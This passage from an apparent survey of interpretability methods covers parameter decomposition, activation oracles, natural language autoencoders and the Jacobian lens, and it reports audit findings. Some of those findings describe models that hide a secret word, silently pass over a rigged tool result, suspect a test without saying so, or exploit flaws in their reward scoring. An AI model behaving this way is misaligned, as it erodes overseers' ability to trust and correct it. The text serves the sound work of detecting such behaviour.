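Transcoders that imitated each MLP accurately would do about equally well in both tests. These transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors. The result is good evidence that VPD stays closer to what the model does, though VPD also trained on more data. According to the published settings, it trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million.

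VPD's parts did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders on a test of how easy they are to understand. A language model was given several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick out the one where it was inactive. VPD did well only after the researchers ignored values of g below 0.1. Like the description scores for SAEs, the test provides little evidence about whether a part is useful.

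### Splitting and stability

VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders was that it produced less feature splitting. The researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available parts. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, regardless of how many they had. When the researchers compared a transcoder with about 4,000 latents per layer to one with 32,000, 57% of the smaller one's latents had more than one close match in the larger one. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%.

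The first paper predicted that splitting would disappear because the parts must add up to the real weights, but that requirement is not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a useless decomposition with a separate part for every text in the training data, each built to produce the right output on that text, and one more part that makes the total match the real weights. It meets the first two aims perfectly and explains nothing. Requiring that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, rules it out. Each text needs only its own part, so the others could be left partly in place, and they would spoil the output.

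VPD did worse on stability. The researchers ran it from different random starting weights and matched each part to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both the reading and the writing directions. Latents from ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, and those from cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower than VPD.

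If VPD had found the one true set of mechanisms in the model, different runs should agree much more than they do. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the old hope of finding a single, complete list of a model's parts.

### Attention spread over several heads

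Anthropic's attribution graphs had failed on many prompts because they held attention fixed. VPD decomposes the attention matrices like any other weight matrices, so it can also break down the computation that determines which earlier tokens the model attends to.

Attention makes this decision with two matrices, a query matrix for the token that is looking back and a key matrix for the tokens it might look at. Each layer of the model has six attention heads, which work in parallel, and researchers usually study them one at a time. With VPD, the score that determines how much token t attends to token s becomes a sum over pairs of parts:

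score = Σ (v_q · x_t) × M_qk × (v_k · x_s)

Here v_q and v_k are the reading directions of a query part and a key part, and x_t and x_s are the activations on the two tokens. M_qk depends only on the weights, the head and the distance between the tokens. In the model's second layer, 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use, so there were 720 pairs.

One pair accounted for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. Both parts were active on more than 95% of tokens, and they favoured short distances in several heads. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query parts had almost no effect. A researcher who studied only the head that attends most strongly to the previous token would have seen just one piece of this behaviour.

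The same query part also works with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the latest boundary in the text, at a short range in some heads and a long range in others. Another query part responds to verbs like "is" and "seems" and directs attention to "it" or "there" earlier in the text, as in "it seems" or "there is". This mechanism is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

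### How many parts a prediction needs

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would keep this prediction when they removed everything else at once, and found that six were enough. Four of them carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

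The probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could choose which of the other parts to leave partly in place, even though the explanation had looked complete and more convincing than the model itself. The researchers then searched for a set that could withstand the adversary. The set they found had 150 parts, but the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443. A circuit for closing an angle bracket grew from 14 parts to 158 in the same way.

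Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a large share of the circuits in earlier research are probably incomplete, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it all at once. Gao and colleagues tested their weight-sparse circuits in roughly this way. They showed that the units in a circuit are necessary, but they did not rule out that other units also matter.

An incomplete circuit can still be informative. The six parts found by the weaker test were almost exactly the ones with the strongest influence in the larger graph. The small circuits also led to a new hypothesis, that the model may predict male pronouns by default. For "The prince lost", the researchers found six parts that were less specific to one gender, and when the model had only those parts, it continued the princess sentence with "his". The weaker test is more of a problem for someone who needs to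 know everything that contributes to an answer, for example to rule out a hidden influence.

### Editing the model by hand

Because the parts are pieces of the real weights, changing one changes the model directly. The researchers chose a part in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but barely or not at all on other colons. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

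For comparison, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA. With 947 training examples, LoRA produced the letter "o" with fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in general text. With only 10, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in general text. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, because the model has several parts devoted to emoticons. They tried only one way of making the edit.

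LoRA also did better than SAE latents on AxBench. A hand edit could be useful when there are very few examples, or when people need to know exactly what changed. The edit itself is quick, but someone must first spend the compute to decompose the weights.

### Scale, cost and usefulness

The model in the VPD experiments is tiny compared with the models people use, yet decomposing it took a lot of computation. A single large network predicts which parts of the model are needed for each token. The published dimensions imply that this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. Researchers also need to adjust the most important training settings for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text, which might take much less computation. Goodfire plans to move on to larger models and expects the method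 will have to change along the way.

The graphs are also incomplete explanations. Like Anthropic's, they show how strongly each part influences the others for one prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's answer from the graph alone. One part influences another through the model's nonlinear functions, and the strength of that influence can change from prompt to prompt. VPD splits up the weights, but the researchers have only begun to study how the parts interact at those functions.

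One reader suggested that the method depends on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens. An author replied that the method had found a mechanism for attending to recent tokens, which the model uses almost everywhere. But the author conceded that several circuits in one layer would be hard to separate with this method if the model used all of them on every token.

Another doubt is how much researchers gain by using the new parts instead of neurons. Neurons are also pieces of the original network, and there is evidence that circuits are often sparse in them. The VPD experiments do not measure this gain because they compared the new parts with transcoders.

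Parameter decomposition has not yet beaten a simpler method on a downstream task. Researchers have mostly measured reconstruction, sparsity and how easy the parts are to describe, as they did for SAEs before 2025. The adversary makes the reconstruction test much harder to pass by accident, and the hand-edit experiment at least included a comparison with a method that people use. Google DeepMind's team would presumably now want to see a practical problem that someone solved with a decomposed model and could not have solved as easily with a probe, a prompt or fine-tuning.

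## Training models to describe activations in words, 2026

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all produce a list of parts, and someone then has to work out what each part means. Other researchers have trained language models to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. A sentence can express a thought that no single latent represents, such as a suspicion that someone writing in English is really a Russian speaker. But the descriptions can also include details that the activation doesn't contain.

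### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles for three open models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each from a copy of the model under study. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation from the original model, scale it to the length of the oracle's own activation, and add the two together.

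The oracles trained on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the model was told to adopt a certain personality, and the oracle had to answer questions about that personality. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The tests were quite different from the training. In one, Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Across four such auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every method that used internals, including SAEs. On one of the four, a method that did not use internals did better than the oracles.

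An oracle can sometimes answer correctly by reconstructing the text behind an activation, in which case its answer reveals nothing a reader couldn't learn from the text. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Text reconstruction cannot explain the secret-word result, because the word was not in the text. But Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also found that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little information. Simple prompting already worked well for detecting hallucinations.

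The post *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, from December 2025, makes a broader case for training such assistants, in reply to both Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision and Gao's ambitious one. It argues that pragmatic work gives too little attention to how networks combine simple steps, and that people may never be able to understand networks fully. It proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the effects of interventions. More data and computing power should make the assistant better, and people could question it about what it has learned.

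The post's example is *Predictive Concept Decoders*, by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025). An encoder compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder must answer questions from that list alone. According to the post, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. The proposal depends on finding tasks that an assistant cannot do well through shortcuts such as reconstructing the input text.

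### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles learn only from questions that researchers can already answer. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method without this restriction, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's three lead authors, was also first author of the 2025 study in which SAE probes brought no average gain across 113 datasets.

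An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives one activation h and writes an explanation z of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor R, which has only the earlier layers, reads z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V from h

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

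Here h̄ is the average activation. The variance explained is 0 if R does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. It does not see any activations. V learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and R learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4.
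2. In the reinforcement learning stage, V writes its own explanations. An explanation earns a higher reward the closer R gets to the original activation, and V becomes more likely to write explanations like it. R meanwhile learns from the same explanations. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

All activations have length 1, so if R's output does too, the squared error is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). Suppose V writes two explanations of the same activation, and R's reconstructions from them have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 with the original. The errors are then 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the first explanation, even if the second describes more accurately what the model is doing.

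This loss does not require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, the explanations sometimes became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it kept the text in English.

Like an SAE, the NLA learns without labels by converting an activation into a form that people can inspect and then reconstructing the activation from it. The NLA uses text instead of a list of active latents, so it has no fixed dictionary, no latents to label, and no problem with concepts that lack a latent of their own. However, nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular sentence, whereas anyone can check the simple calculation that makes an SAE latent active.

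### Findings from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

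In another test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem.

NLAs can also be used to steer a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet that the model plans to end with "rabbit". They took the explanation at the line break, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", made related edits, and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse", but in a second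 experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in explanations about even numbers made the model more likely to choose odd ones. A random vector had less effect.

The most important use was to look for a model's unspoken suspicions that it was being tested. Researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

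Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents, so the researchers tried changes that should raise or lower suspicion. Steering the model towards awareness of tests raised the measured rate, steering it away lowered the rate, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but not that the model suspected a test in exactly 16% of cases. In a blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 tokens covered too little of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes might also detect unspoken suspicion.

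### The auditing test

Anthropic also ran a controlled comparison using the model from the 2025 auditing game. This time the auditor was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd behaviors exploited documented flaws in the systems that score its answers.

Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools, including an SAE. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the scoring flaws behind them. When agents could search all the training data, NLAs still raised the success rate, but SAEs did not reliably help. When agents could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the documents about the flaws, searching worked well and adding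 an NLA did not help.

SAE research lacked this kind of comparison before 2025, and the NLA did better in it. But at least 85% of the agents that had an NLA and no training data still failed. The researchers had also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a latent for the scoring flaws. Descriptions from an NLA at a later layer included particular habits but not the flaws, and an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the documents. That is a legitimate advantage in an audit, but it makes it harder to tell whether the information came from the activation or the verbalizer.

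### Invented details and high costs

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation included a historical source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in explanations and check important findings by other means.

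False claims about the model's reasoning are not as easy to catch as false claims about the text, and the verbalizer may infer things that the activation does not contain. Even an accurate description of an activation does not show that the model uses the information.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Explaining each activation then takes about 500 tokens of output, so it is impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes and SAEs are much better suited to constant monitoring. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, so some of the compute can be shared.

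### Good reconstructions from false explanations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every activation about cats and "cat" for every activation about dogs. The reconstructor could learn the swap, and the reconstruction score would be perfect. Anthropic had found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. This is evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true, because a false statement is still false after translation.

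An experiment from summer 2026 came close to this case. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. For one NLA, they asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start.

| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
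| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, though more than 99% of the second one's claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of an explanation about the last token matters most for reconstruction. Training did remove useless content. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps.

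Their model was small, and they used less data than Anthropic did. They report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Yet that NLA explained only 0.61 of the variance, while theirs explained 0.70. Variance explained is therefore a poor way to compare how truthful two NLAs are, much as reconstruction error was a poor guide to how useful an SAE was.

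In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They report that another language model could use the explanations to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time, but that more than 75% of the explanations' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. That figure overstates the errors, because a correct report of an unspoken plan would also count as unsupported. When they trained their own NLAs, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

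Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, based on how well an explanation helps the reconstructor remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. The ordinary reconstructor, which doesn't see this copy, gains nothing from an explanation that narrows the activation down to two exactly opposite directions, because their average is zero. With the noisy copy, the same explanation can help. NLAs trained this way were still much more useful than after the warm start alone, and their unsupported claims increased less than with ordinary training.

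### Do the explanations help predict behaviour?

The most discouraging result came in August 2026 from a team that included Kantamneni. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs help explain ordinary behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" nearly eliminated the error. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, using the transcript either alone or with one of the tools.

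None of the three tools improved the predictions on either model. For Gemma, the difference in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 regardless of how much the agent could use them. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how they were connected. The NLA output included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

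The same paper casts doubt on the value of NLAs for generating hypotheses. The researchers gave older Claude models descriptions of the behaviour in four of Anthropic's case studies, including the foreign-language replies and the ignored tool result. In at least 60% of attempts, one of the model's first three guesses was the cause that the NLA had suggested. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, asking a language model is an obvious baseline that the original case studies did not include.

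The prediction test covers behaviour that anyone can investigate by editing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that interpretability matters most where this is impossible, such as when a model may suspect a test without saying so. They attribute the tools' better results in auditing games to narrow fine-tuning, which can leave a concept in the activations that an auditor can spot because it is unrelated to the conversation. By contrast, the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually already in the prompt.

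Anthropic kept using NLAs, including in its work on Claude Opus 4.8. In November, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3 8B on tasks modelled on audits. The tasks were to identify the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book and the age group of a blogger. Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text itself, so the explanations brought out information in its activations that it could not readily give in direct answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add when a strong model can read the same text.

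Bazzani and Mossing also found that every score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Explanations became worse at identifying a book's period and at mentioning plausible methods for solving maths problems. Giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and from earlier tokens helped on some tasks. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps made explanations more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

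### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a way to put activations into words without training a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures what an activation makes a model likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

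J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ changes the final activations at the same token and later ones. J_ℓ averages this derivative over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than its use of a concept in one context. W is the model's table for turning a final activation into token scores, and norm is its usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words.

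This brings back a fixed dictionary, with one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. But nobody has to label the directions. Each is defined by its effect on the output, whereas the SAE labels in AxBench described only what activated a latent.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens before the model answered. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the vectors for various concepts into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

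Gurnee and colleagues compare this small part of the model's activity to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The finding is a reason to be cautious about relying on variance explained, because an SAE or NLA could rebuild most of an activation and still lose much of what the model can report.

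The lens has also been useful in audits. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit scoring flaws, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model was given a safety test. Removing the directions for such words sometimes revealed harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. However, the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, and does not show how the words on its list are related. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the activation, without J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues found that it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers.
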